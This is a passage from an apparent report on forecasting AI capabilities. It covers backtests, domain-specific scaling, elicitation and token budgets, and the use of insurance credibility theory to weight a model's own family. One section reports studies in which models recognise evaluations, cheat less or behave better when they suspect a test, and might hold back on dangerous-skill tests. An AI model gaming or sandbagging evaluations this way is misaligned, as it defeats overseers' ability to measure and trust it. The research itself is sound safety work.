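Developers get more ability from the same compute each year, so a comparison with old models of the same size tends to underestimate the new model's abilities. Accounting for release date roughly corrects for this. In Apollo Research's comparison of six forecasting methods, Pimpale and colleagues treat release date as a combined measure of better algorithms and growing compute.

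Two of their methods predicted benchmark scores directly, from either compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general ability score, then used it to predict the benchmark score. They measured general ability with either PC-1, the main factor from Ruan's method, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A model's rating rises when people prefer its answers, and by more when the other model has a high rating.

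To backtest the methods, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. They repeated this for six benchmarks and counted only errors on frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model, or no model with less compute, had beaten. The table gives the root-mean-square error, where 0.10 means a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

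| Intermediate score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings as the intermediate step in predicting benchmark scores from release dates. PC-1 gave the smallest error and Elo the second smallest, but nearly every leading model had a public Elo rating, while some lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1. PC-1 also stops being useful once models score near the maximum on all its benchmarks. Elo ratings have no such ceiling, but they depend on which other models are in the pool, so the same rating can represent a different level of capability a year later. Pimpale and colleagues ruled out compute because developers had stopped disclosing it for most leading models.

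The usefulness of release date depends on which models a forecaster wants to predict. In a separate backtest on all the models, including weak ones, date was the worst single predictor, with an error of 0.146, compared with 0.102 for compute, 0.080 for Elo and 0.068 for PC-1. Developers release weak and strong models in the same month, so date is a poor guide to the capability of a model picked at random. The best available model improves more steadily. A developer should therefore use date to predict a model it expects to be among the best, but not a small or specialised one.

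The backtest is too small to show which method is best. There were few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months. The frontier is also defined differently for each input, so the two columns of the table may not cover the same models. The evidence that date predicts better than compute is fairly good for the two-step methods, but the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be chance.

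### Training data and the dangerous domain

Training data affect how fast a model improves in each subject as well as how good it is overall. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models to study this, 85 on each of three collections of text, with between 10^18 and 10^20 operations of compute. They compared a model's error in one domain with its error in another and fitted the ratio as

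G(C) = γ · C^δ

where γ sets the initial gap and δ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If δ is negative the gap closes as compute grows, if it is positive the gap widens, and if it is zero the ratio stays the same.

Gaps in loss between academic subjects mostly closed. On one collection of text, loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56, while loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to about 1.61. A forecaster who assumed a constant ratio between the two losses would have predicted a humanities loss of 2.01.

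Models improved at different rates on regional varieties of English. The gap with US English narrowed for Canadian English but widened for Sri Lankan and Nigerian English. On one collection, models started out better at Nigerian English than at Singaporean English, but the order reversed at about 6 × 10^19 operations. Models improved faster on varieties with more English speakers online, with a correlation of at least 0.82, which suggests that the amount of relevant text affects the rate of improvement.

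Held and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to answers endorsing risky behaviour. Endorsement of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication rose with compute, while endorsement of scheming and resisting correction stayed flat or fell. An average over all five would have hidden this split. But these tests measure which statements a model endorses, not whether it could copy itself or deceive anyone.

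An average scaling curve can therefore be accurate overall but misleading about one dangerous domain. If virology improves faster than the average, a forecast based on general loss will be too low, and the error will grow with the target's compute. Adding or removing biology papers between generations may also change how fast virology improves. Forecasters can reduce this error by fitting a separate curve to the domain, using models of several sizes. When Held and colleagues trained a single small design on more text, the gaps between varieties of English barely moved, but the gaps changed when they increased model size. All of this evidence comes from small models. The largest used about 1/380,000 of the compute that Meta budgeted for Llama 3, so the direction of a gap at that scale may not hold for a leading model.

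Training data also matters when comparing models from different developers. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* reports that the best balance between language and programming tasks came when code made up 15 to 25 percent of the training data, and that models trained on more web text tended to do worse on truthfulness. These are correlations among existing models, so changing the share of code might not have the same effect in a new model. They are still a reason to doubt a hacking forecast that ignores how much code each comparison model was trained on.

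### Post-training and elicitation

A change in post-training can break a trend that held for years. Apollo Research based its forecasts almost entirely on models from a period when pre-training drove most progress. It warned that even its higher forecasts could be too low because of reinforcement learning on agent tasks, which rewards a model for completing them. A developer can partly correct for this by giving some older models the new post-training, though the weakest may gain little from it.

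Elicitation can matter as much as the choice of model. Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple scaffolding on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and it solved about 33 percent. The same model had solved 62.2 percent with the best scaffolding on the public leaderboard. The forecasts for January 2026 were 54 percent with simple scaffolding and 87 percent with the best.

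The benefit of elicitation can grow with ability, so subtracting a fixed number of points does not correct for differences in elicitation. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for models answering school mathematics problems directly and for models prompted to reason step by step. On their curves, a model comparable to a Llama 2 model trained with 10^22 operations solves about 2 percent of the problems directly and 3 percent with reasoning. At 10^24 operations, it solves 18 percent directly and 64 percent with reasoning. A developer that tried step-by-step reasoning only on small models would have concluded that it made little difference.

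The number of tokens that testers allow has a similar effect. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, another group that tests models' hacking skills, gave models much larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and added a tool that condensed the record of earlier work to fit in the model's memory. For about 8 percent of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, and they gained more from the extra tokens than older models did.

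Two tests of the same model can belong to different reference classes if they use different token budgets. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. A forecaster who compared an old model's score at the small budget with a new model's score at the large one would mistake the effect of the extra tokens for progress. If the old model had the larger budget instead, the comparison could hide real progress.

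AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, about 5 in its example. This suggests a simple way to adjust for different budgets. However, AISI made too few attempts to estimate exact success rates, and it notes that results from METR suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks. An adjustment taken from older models will also be too small for newer ones, so it is safer to test both at several budgets. This is affordable for many tasks, since AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Outsiders often cannot make the adjustment at all, because evaluators do not consistently report their budget limits.

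### Models that suspect a test

Even with the same tasks, tools and budget, results may not be comparable if the newer model is more likely to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for this recognition in its models' internal activity. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), says the company found signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three other recent models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the US level within months. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a broader weakening of the properties that let people keep track of what AI systems are doing.

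It is less clear how much this changes test results. cheema points out that Anthropic published almost nothing about the size or direction of the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), reports a small experiment in which two versions of one model responded very differently. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the result very tentative, and tried only one added line, in an environment built to tempt models into cheating.

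Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them substantially if it was wrong. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line described the test as measuring agent behaviour.

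These experiments concern how models behave, but a model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort capability scores. If graders count an undetected shortcut as a solved task, a model that stops cheating when it suspects a test will score lower without being less capable. A model might also hold back on a test of dangerous skills. Testers can estimate the effect by running old and new models with several descriptions of the test's purpose. If the descriptions change one model's score much more than the other's, the two scores are poor evidence of a trend.

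None of these studies tested all the features together, so the features' order of importance is uncertain. Elicitation is still the best place to start, because it produced some of the largest differences and a developer can match it by rerunning its older models with the methods used on the new one. Matching training data is much harder, since it can require training new comparison models.

| Feature | What goes wrong if a forecaster ignores it | Can the forecaster adjust for it? | Can outsiders observe it? |
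|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Forecasts from smaller models are too low | Yes, with a scaling curve for one family | Rarely for leading models |
| Loss | Models with equal compute look equally able | Yes, if the training data are the same | Mostly for open models only |
| Tuning | Scale gets credit for better settings | Only by tuning the small models again | Rarely |
| General ability | Differences in efficiency between families distort the forecast | Yes, with observational scaling laws | Usually, from public scores |
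| Release date | Old models make forecasts too low | Roughly, for frontier models | Yes |
| Training data | An average curve hides a fast-improving domain | Partly, with a separate curve for the domain | Seldom in detail |
| Post-training | Old trends miss newly added skills | Partly, by giving older models the same training | Seldom in detail |
| Elicitation and token budget | Test conditions look like progress, or hide it | Yes, by running the tests again | Only if testers report it |
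| Suspicion of a test | The same test measures different things | Partly, by varying the description of the test | Partly, from what models write |

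## How much weight should a model's own family get?

Even after matching test conditions and adjusting for compute, a developer can have two sets of comparison models that give different predictions. The smaller models in the target's own family, its *siblings*, resemble it closely, but there may be only three of them. Other developers' models are far more numerous but less similar. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, have dealt with the same problem for more than a century, using methods they call *credibility theory*.

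Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, give the example of a driver who has had three accidents in five years, or 0.6 a year, when the average driver has 0.2. Charging for 0.6 accidents a year would put too much trust in one short record, since good drivers sometimes have bad luck. Charging for 0.2 would ignore the record altogether. The best estimate probably lies somewhere in between, and actuaries calculate it as a weighted average:

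estimate = Z × own + (1 − Z) × other

Here "own" is the accident rate in the driver's record and "other" is the rate among drivers in general. The weight Z, called the *credibility factor*, runs from 0 to 1. If Z is 0.25, the estimate for this driver is 0.3 accidents a year. A. W. Whitney proposed this kind of average in 1918, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Credibility theory*.

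Reichenbach's rule required a forecaster to pick a single reference class. A weighted average can combine a narrow class with a wide one, but someone still has to choose the weight Z and decide what the other evidence should be.

### Weights that keep prices stable

Early actuaries wanted to prevent random swings in prices. In their method, *limited fluctuation credibility*, an actuary first works out how many claims a group needs before its price can be based on its own data alone.

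If claims arrive independently and a group's expected number of claims is n, the actual number has a standard deviation of about √n, which is 1/√n of the expected number. An actuary might require the actual number to fall within 5 percent of the expected number 90 percent of the time. In a normal distribution, 90 percent of results lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so 1.645/√n must be at most 0.05, which requires 1,082 expected claims. This threshold is n₀, and a group that reaches it gets Z = 1.

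A smaller group gets a weight that shrinks its random variation to the level the actuary accepts at n₀. The variation in Z × own is proportional to Z/√n. Setting this equal to 1/√n₀ gives

Z = √(n/n₀)

Suppose carpenters pay $10 per $100 of payroll for insurance against workplace injuries, and a price based only on their recent claims would be $5. If the recent data contain 271 claims, about a quarter of the standard, Z is 0.5 and the new price is $7.50.

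This weight does not depend on how good the other evidence is. Feldblum's *The Complement of Credibility* gives an extreme example of the problem this can cause. A regulator who knows nothing about a new kind of insurance picks a random number, $670, as its price. Five years of sparse claims then point to $245. If the weight on the claims, Z, is 0.4, the new price is $500, even though the $670 was random. An actuary who wanted only the most accurate estimate would use $245. Customers and regulators dislike sudden jumps in price, but a developer forecasting a model's hacking skill has little reason to stay close to an earlier guess.

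### Weights that minimise the error

In 1967 the actuary Hans Bühlmann chose a different goal, the smallest expected squared error. Suppose that results within a group have variance v, and that the groups' true averages vary around the overall average with variance a. The average of n results from one group then misses that group's true average with an expected squared error of v/n, while the overall average misses it with an expected squared error of a. If the two errors are independent, the weighted estimate has an expected squared error of

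Z² · v/n + (1 − Z)² · a

This is smallest when

Z = n/(n + k), where k = v/a

A group's own data therefore get more weight when there are more data, when the data are less noisy, and when groups differ more from one another. If all groups have the same true average, a is zero, so the group's own data get no weight.

Mahler and Dean illustrate the calculation with 100 dice, of which 60 have four sides, 30 have six and 10 have eight. Someone picks a die at random, rolls it once and asks for a prediction of its next roll. The average roll over all the dice is 3. Rolls of the same die have an average variance of 2.15, and the dice's own averages have a variance of 0.45, so k is about 4.8 and a single roll gets a weight of 0.17. After a roll of 6, the prediction is 0.17 × 6 + 0.83 × 3, or about 3.5.

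A full Bayesian calculation gives 3.7, because a 6 rules out the four-sided dice. Bühlmann's formula gives the best linear prediction from the data, so it cannot take that kind of evidence into account. A developer may have similar evidence about a model, such as a large addition of programming data, and would need to account for it separately.

Actuaries rarely know v and a, so they estimate them from several groups. Dean's *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains the usual method for groups with n results each. Actuaries estimate v as the average variance within the groups. To estimate a, they take the variance of the groups' observed averages and subtract v/n, the amount that chance alone is expected to add.

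The subtraction can fail when there is little data. In one of the textbook's exercises, one policyholder makes 3, 0 and 0 claims in three years, and another makes 3, 0 and 3. Each record has a variance of 3. The averages are 1 and 2, which have a variance of 0.5, and subtracting 3/3 leaves −0.5. A variance can't be negative, so the actuary has no usable estimate of k and must get one from more data or from judgment.

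### From insurance to a model family

An invented example shows how this could work for an AI model. A developer measures success on a hacking test in logits and fits one curve to the results of many model families, adjusting for training compute. The curve predicts −1.0 logits for the target model, a success rate of 27 percent. Three smaller models from the target's family scored 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 logits above the curve, an average of 0.6. Across all the families, the average variance within a family is 0.30 and the variance between families is 0.20.

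These variances give k = 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. With three siblings, Z = 3/(3 + 1.5) = 0.67. The developer adds 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.4 to the curve's prediction and gets −0.6 logits, or 35 percent.

| Evidence | Z | Added to the curve | Prediction in logits | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-family curve only | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Curve and one sibling, 0.6 above it | 0.40 | 0.24 | −0.76 | 32% |
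| Curve and three siblings | 0.67 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 35% |
| Siblings only | 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 40% |

The three siblings' own scores have a variance of only 0.16. The formula uses the average for all families, 0.30, because three results are too few to show how much one family varies. The calculation also assumes that the family's lead over the curve stays the same as its models grow, which may not be true.

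Actuaries use the same structure to predict death rates. *Forecasting sub-population mortality using credibility theory* (2025) starts with a general model of a large population and uses credibility weights to adjust it for a smaller group within that population.

Under the square-root rule, the developer would have to choose a tolerance. For the siblings' average to be within 0.25 logits of the family's true lead 90 percent of the time, the developer would need 13 siblings. Three siblings would then get a weight of 0.48, and the forecast would be 33 percent. Doubling the tolerance to 0.5 logits would raise the weight to 0.96 and the forecast to 40 percent. The data don't favour either tolerance, so Bühlmann's formula suits a forecaster better.

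The exact value of Z may not matter much. Feldblum cites work by Mahler showing that, in insurance, many weighting formulas perform about equally well if their weights fall within a reasonable range. In the invented example, raising Z from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the forecast only from 33 to 37 percent. Changing the other evidence could move it much further.

### Choosing the other evidence

Actuaries call the evidence that receives the remaining weight, 1 − Z, the *complement of credibility*. Feldblum was responding to a paper by Boor, also titled *The Complement of Credibility*, which argues that actuaries should give this evidence at least as much attention as the group's own data. When a group has little data, its price depends mostly on the complement.

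Boor lists six qualities of a good complement. It should be accurate, unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average), available, easy to calculate and related to the group in a way that people can understand. Its errors should also be independent of the errors in the group's own data. Public scores from other developers' models, for example, are easy to get, but they may be biased if the testers used weaker elicitation.

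These qualities often conflict. In one of Boor's examples, customers in one class cost $50 each last year, while similar classes averaged $55 and all classes together averaged $68. The overall average uses the most data but appears about $15 too high for this class, so Boor prefers the $55. The class's own three-year average, $64, is a poor complement because it includes last year's losses and therefore much of the same random error. A developer choosing between all published models and a few similar families faces much the same choice.

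Sometimes the best complement is a related group with a known difference. Boor imagines an insurer that covers many art shops but very few picture-framing shops. The insurer can start from the art shops' fire rate and add 10 percent of the gap between that rate and the lumberyards' rate, to account for the wood and sawdust in framing shops. If art shops paid $1.00 and lumberyards paid $3.00, framing shops would pay $1.20. The 10 percent is a judgment, but anyone can see its purpose and dispute its size. A developer planning its first coding model could likewise start from its general models and add an explicit allowance for the extra programming data.

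Estimating such differences from first principles can go badly wrong. American insurers once needed workers' compensation prices for hundreds of trades in states that had no claims records yet. According to Feldblum, actuaries carefully adjusted Massachusetts data for differences in the benefits each state's law provided, but later claims contradicted the results. They might calculate that one state's costs would be 25 percent above another's when they turned out to be 15 percent below. Costs also depended on things that were hard to quantify, such as how often injured workers hired lawyers.

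The actuary Frank Harwayne instead measured the overall difference between states from their claims. Boor gives an example with three states, S, T and U, and two trades. The first trade has cost 2.00 per unit of insurance in state S, and an actuary wants a complement for this figure.

1. The actuary calculates the overall cost in state S, which is 2.86.
2. The actuary recalculates the other states' overall costs as if they had the same mix of trades as S. This gives 3.88 for T and 3.42 for U.
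3. The first trade cost 3.67 in T. Multiplying this by 2.86/3.88 brings it to S's general level, 2.70. The same step changes U's figure from 2.22 to 1.86.
4. The actuary averages 2.70 and 1.86, weighting each by the amount of insurance the trade had in that state. The result, 2.39, is the complement.

In an AI forecast, model families could replace states, and kinds of test could replace trades. A developer could measure its family's overall lead on a common mix of ordinary tests, shift the other families' hacking scores by that amount, and use the shifted scores as the complement. This works only if whatever causes the overall lead affects hacking scores about as much as it affects scores on the other tests. Harwayne made the same assumption about trades. It is doubtful for AI models, since Held and colleagues found that models improve at different rates in different domains.

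### When two sources share their errors

Boor gives a formula for how much a second source helps. Let τ₁² and τ₂² be the average squared errors of two unbiased sources, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. With the best possible weights, the combined estimate has an average squared error of

τ₁²τ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (τ₁² + τ₂² − 2ρτ₁τ₂)

If the sources are equally accurate, with squared error τ², this simplifies to τ²(1 + ρ)/2. Combining them halves the squared error if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but reduces it by only a tenth, to 0.9τ², if ρ is 0.8.

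Averaging reduces only the part of the error that the sources do not share. At a correlation of 0.8, the shared part makes up 80 percent of each source's squared error, and averaging two sources halves the other 20 percent. Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps. Five would leave 84 percent of the original squared error, and no number of them could bring it below 80 percent.

If one source is less accurate than another, a high correlation between their errors can make it useless. In the invented example, the siblings' average estimates the family's true lead with a squared error of 0.30/3 = 0.10, and the all-family curve's is 0.20. Combining them reduces the error to 0.067 if their errors are independent. If the correlation is 0.71, the combined error is 0.10 and the curve adds nothing. At higher correlations the formula gives the curve a negative weight, which Boor considers contrary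 to the whole idea of credibility.

Forecasts from different model families could easily share errors. Developers train on much of the same public text and often adopt similar methods at about the same time. If a new kind of post-training greatly improves hacking, forecasts based on siblings or outside models that lacked it will be too low. The forecaster can also introduce a shared error. Boor warns that applying the same inflation adjustment to a group's data and to the data from outside the group makes their errors dependent. Applying one faulty scaling curve to every model family would do the same.

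The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have published a measurement of how strongly forecast errors correlate across model families. A developer with enough past forecasts could estimate the correlation by checking whether the family-based and outside forecasts tended to miss in the same direction. Without that estimate, agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were known to be independent.

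Feldblum disputes part of Boor's account, arguing that if the goal is accuracy, there is no real distinction between data that receive the credibility and data that receive the complement. In his view, an actuary should use every good source and choose all the weights together. Harwayne's full method already combined three sources: the trade's record in the state, its adjusted record in other states and the existing price. A developer following this approach would give siblings, older models and outside models separate weights, which requires estimating the correlation between each pair.

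Feldblum also argues that independence matters most when a group's own data may be biased. An insurer with 500 drivers in a class worries mainly about random variation, which more years of data will reduce. An insurer with five businesses in a class has to worry that those five are unusually safe or dangerous, which more years of data from the same five will not correct. A family of three sibling models is closer to the second case. If its developer trained all three on problems resembling the test, their scores will overstate their hacking skill however often testers repeat the test.

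Other developers' models are useful because they are less likely to have the same fault. Boor says the same of competitors' prices, whose errors come mostly from differences between companies. An insurer has to adjust those prices before using them. If a competitor charges $100 and pays out 75 percent of it in claims, an insurer that expects claims to be 10 percent higher would use about $83 as its complement. A developer can make a similar adjustment for another company's model only if it knows how that company trained and tested the model.

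### A professional rule for relevant data

American actuaries have a written standard for these choices, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Credibility Procedures* (Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25, 2013). It applies when actuaries blend a group's own data with other data, which the standard calls "relevant experience". The other data should resemble the group in the characteristics that matter, such as the kind of people insured and the frequency and size of claims. Actuaries should not use dissimilar data that they cannot adjust to be similar.

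For AI forecasts, this rule would exclude an older model that testers gave a much smaller token budget than the target model will get, unless they can rerun it with the larger budget or know how much the extra tokens would have helped.

Giving doubtful data a small weight reduces the bias they add to the forecast but doesn't remove it, and Bühlmann's formula gives the best weight only for unbiased sources. If weak elicitation makes the outside models' scores a full logit too low, giving them a weight of one third still lowers the forecast by a third of a logit. Leaving them out avoids this error but makes the forecast depend more heavily on the siblings.

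The standard also tells actuaries to consider how much the other data overlap with the group's own. In the invented example, the developer would count the siblings twice if it also used them to fit the all-family curve. Their high scores would raise the curve and make the family's lead look smaller than it is. The developer can avoid this by fitting the curve without the siblings.

Much of the standard relies on professional judgment. Actuaries decide which characteristics matter, and they may assign full, partial or zero credibility without a rigorous model. They should disclose their procedure when they think disclosure is appropriate. Judgment leaves room for abuse. Feldblum quotes a prominent pricing actuary who said in 1988 that he chose whichever credibility factor gave him the rate he needed. A developer that wants a reassuring forecast could choose Z the same way, unless it fixes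 the method before seeing the siblings' results.

### Who belongs to the family?

Credibility theory gives weights to groups that someone has already defined. Defining those groups is still difficult in insurance. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (2026) proposes an automated way to sort group life insurance customers into risk groups.

Researchers define model families differently. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) requires the models in a family to have the same training and differ only in scale. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) treats a family as a "working grouping" of models with similar data, designs and pre-training. It puts the base Llama 3 models and the versions with further training in separate families because the effect of that training is hard to predict.

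The definition of family can change the forecast as much as the weighting does. Suppose only one of the three siblings in the invented example had the same post-training as the target, and the developer counts only that one as family. Its weight is 0.4 if k stays at 1.5. The forecast falls to 28 percent if this is the sibling that scored 0.2 logits above the curve, but stays at 35 percent, the same as with all three, if it is the one that scored 1.0 above. In practice k would change too, since stricter definitions usually make families smaller and more uniform.

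Families are small even under the looser definitions. The released families that van Adrichem and colleagues studied, three Qwen families and Gemma-3, had five or six sizes each. If the largest model is the target, four or five siblings remain, which get a weight of 0.73 or 0.77 at k = 1.5.

The small number of families is a bigger problem, because it makes the estimate of the variance between them imprecise. Suppose a developer has results for six families with three models each, and the true variances match those in the invented example. Even if the developer knows the variance within families exactly and the families' leads follow a normal distribution, its estimate of the variance between families will be zero or negative about one time in ten. The middle 95 percent of possible estimates would give weights from 0 to 0.87 and forecasts from 27 to 38 percent. With 170 families, the weights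 would range only from about 0.57 to 0.73.

Cai and colleagues had data on 285 models from 170 families. Their method is closely related to credibility theory, though they don't use that name. It assumes that ability depends on training inputs in the same way in every family, and adds a family effect drawn from a shared distribution. Estimating each effect from both the family's own data and the shared distribution is a form of *partial pooling*, as is Bühlmann's formula. Their proof that the estimates approach the true values requires the number of families to grow, and they assume that families are independent once the model accounts for their measured features and family effects. They also used ordinary public benchmarks, which cover far more families than most tests of dangerous capabilities. AISI's *HiBayES* applies related methods to advanced evaluations, but its purpose is to measure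 what existing models can do.

No published forecast of AI capabilities appears to use credibility theory, so the example with three siblings is only an illustration. The nearest published use on an AI system is in car insurance, where *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied Bühlmann's method to 648 crashes of Waymo's self-driving cars in four American metropolitan areas. Each area's own record got a weight between 0.12 and 0.46. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles against an overall rate of 5.59, and its weight of 0.46 gave an estimate of 4.37. Austin had a much higher rate, 10.15, but so few miles that its estimate was only 6.12.

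Jang then left out each area in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Methods that allowed areas to differ did much better than one that gave them all the same rate. Giving similar areas more weight brought no clear further gain, but four areas were too few to show whether it could. In simulations where similarity did matter, Jang needed about twelve areas for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the right similarity measure outperformed a cruder one. A developer that wants to give similar model families more weight may need about as many families to test whether its similarity measure improves predictions.

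## How should the weights change when the prediction goes beyond the data?

The forecast of 35 percent depends on the family's lead over the all-family curve staying the same as its models grow. Suppose the three siblings were trained with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations and had leads of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 logits, in that order. The lead grew by 0.4 logits with each tenfold increase in compute. The average lead of 0.6 is the lead at 10^24 operations, but the target will use 10^26. If the lead keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach 1.4 logits at the target, and the target will succeed 60 percent of the time.

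A weighted average of the three leads cannot reach 1.4, because the highest lead is 1.0. The developer also has to estimate the *slope* of the lead, meaning how much it changes with each tenfold increase, and decide how much to trust that estimate. Over a long extrapolation, three results give much weaker evidence about the slope than about the average, so the slope needs its own weight.

### A weighted trend that fell outside both its sources

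Insurers in the 1970s had a similar problem. Inflation was raising the cost of claims, and they needed to project that cost separately for each American state, including small states with erratic records. *Credibility for Regression Models with Application to Trend* (Hachemeister, 1975) extended Bühlmann's formula from averages to trend lines. Its data were the average costs of bodily injury claims from car accidents in five states over the 12 quarters from July 1970 to June 1973. The largest state had 100,155 claims and the smallest, state 4, had 4,152.

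Hachemeister fitted a straight line to each state's costs and another to all five states together, then combined each state's line with the overall one. Each line has a level and a slope, so the credibility factor became a two-by-two matrix. This lets a state's level affect its estimated slope, and vice versa.

Costs had risen by $27.81 a quarter in state 4 and by $43.35 a quarter in the five states together. The combined line for state 4 rose by only $10.85 a quarter, more slowly than either of the lines that went into it, a result Hachemeister called "distressing".

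This happened because the estimated variances imply a correlation of about 0.99 between a state's cost level and how fast its costs were rising. State 4's costs were well below average, which pulled its estimated slope down and outweighed both of the observed trends. Five states are far too few to establish such a close relation. An AI forecaster with data on a handful of model families could make the same mistake and predict slow progress for a weak family, even though its own results and its competitors' both point to faster progress.

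Hachemeister kept each state's own level and weighted only the slope. State 4's slope got a weight of 0.485, which puts the combined trend at about $36 a quarter, between the two sources' trends. The largest state's slope got a weight above 0.95. This works for insurers with thousands of claims, but a developer with three sibling models is unsure of the family's level as well as its slope.

### Measuring the level at the centre of the data

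Bühlmann and Gisler (1997), in *Credibility in the Regression case Revisited*, found a way to weight both the level and the slope of a fitted line. Actuaries had usually defined the level as the line's value at time zero, which in Hachemeister's data lies just outside the observed period. An error in the slope changes the line's value at that point. Bühlmann and Gisler instead measured the level at the average of the observed times, where errors in the slope don't affect it. If the groups' true levels and slopes are also uncorrelated, an actuary can weight each separately with Bühlmann's ordinary formula. The weighted level and the weighted slope then each lie between the two values they combine.

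That condition may not hold, because the variances still implied a correlation of about 0.98 after Hachemeister converted them to the centre of the data. Hachemeister suspected that costs rise by similar percentages everywhere, which would give expensive states larger increases in dollars, and suggested fitting exponential trends instead.

AI forecasters have a further difficulty because model families cover different ranges of compute. Hachemeister's states all reported the same 12 quarters, so their data had nearly the same centre. If the families' levels and slopes are uncorrelated at 10^24 operations, they must be correlated at every other amount, because families with steeper slopes will tend to have higher levels at 10^25 and lower levels at 10^23. A forecaster therefore has to choose one reference point for all the families and check whether levels and slopes are roughly uncorrelated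 there.

In the invented example, the siblings' centre is 10^24 operations. The family's level there is 0.6 logits above the curve, and its weight of 0.67 contributes 0.4 logits, as before. The developer needs two variances to weight the slope. One is the sampling variance, the error that comes from estimating the slope with only three models:

sampling variance = σ² / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x is a sibling's compute in tenfold steps, x̄ is the average of those values, and σ² is the variance of individual models around their family's line. The siblings stand at −1, 0 and 1 steps from the centre, so the sum of squares is 2. Keeping the earlier figure of 0.30 for σ² gives a sampling variance of 0.15. The other variance describes how much true slopes differ between families. Suppose the developer estimates this at 0.05. The weight is then

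Z = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25

The target is two tenfold steps from the centre, so the prediction is

−1.0 + 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 2 = −0.4 logits

The developer raised the forecast success rate from 35 to 40 percent because the family's lead has been growing, but kept it well below the 60 percent on the family's own trend line.

The slope's weight depends heavily on how far apart the siblings are in compute. If each had used only about three times the compute of the one before, the slope's sampling variance would be 0.60 and its weight would fall to 0.08. A developer that trains small models for forecasting should therefore spread them over a wide range of compute.

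### The width of the forecast

The 40 percent forecast has three sources of error, and the developer can add their variances. After weighting, the uncertainty about the family's level is (1 − 0.67) × 0.20, or 0.067. The uncertainty about its slope is (1 − 0.25) × 0.05, which the developer multiplies by 2² because the target is two steps from the centre, giving 0.15. The target will also differ from its family's line by chance, as every model does, and that adds 0.30:

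0.067 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.517

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, 0.72 logits. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of −0.4, from about −1.58 to 0.78 logits. This corresponds to success rates of about 17 to 69 percent. The calculation treats the all-family curve as if the developer knew it exactly.

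| Method | Prediction in logits | Predicted success rate | Variance | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the level, ignore the family's slope | −0.6 | 35% | 0.567 | 14–65% |
| Weight both the level and the slope | −0.4 | 40% | 0.517 | 17–69% |
| Use the family's own line | 0.4 | 60% | 1.000 | 22–89% |

Weighting the slope reduces the variance by only 9 percent compared with ignoring it, because three siblings provide little evidence about the slope. Trusting the slope fully nearly doubles the variance. *Selection of Credibility Regression Models* (Bühlmann and Bühlmann, 1999) gives exact formulas for the expected squared error under different models, so that actuaries can use that error to choose a model.

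Uncertainty about the slope grows with the square of the distance. Its contribution would rise from 0.15 to 0.34 for a target at 10^27 operations and to 0.60 at 10^28, which is twice the contribution of chance differences between models.

An interval for the next model is wider than an interval for the family's line. *A Practical Model for Bayesian Trend Credibility* (Ranney, 2023) gives an insurance example in which the 95 percent range for the true growth in claim costs was 2.0 to 6.0 percent a year. The range for a newly measured growth rate was wider, 1.65 to 6.45 percent, because measurements have random error. In the invented example, leaving out the 0.30 would narrow the 90 percent interval to about 24 to 59 percent, but that interval would describe the family's line at 10^26 operations, not the test result the developer is trying to predict.

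### How quickly old evidence loses its value

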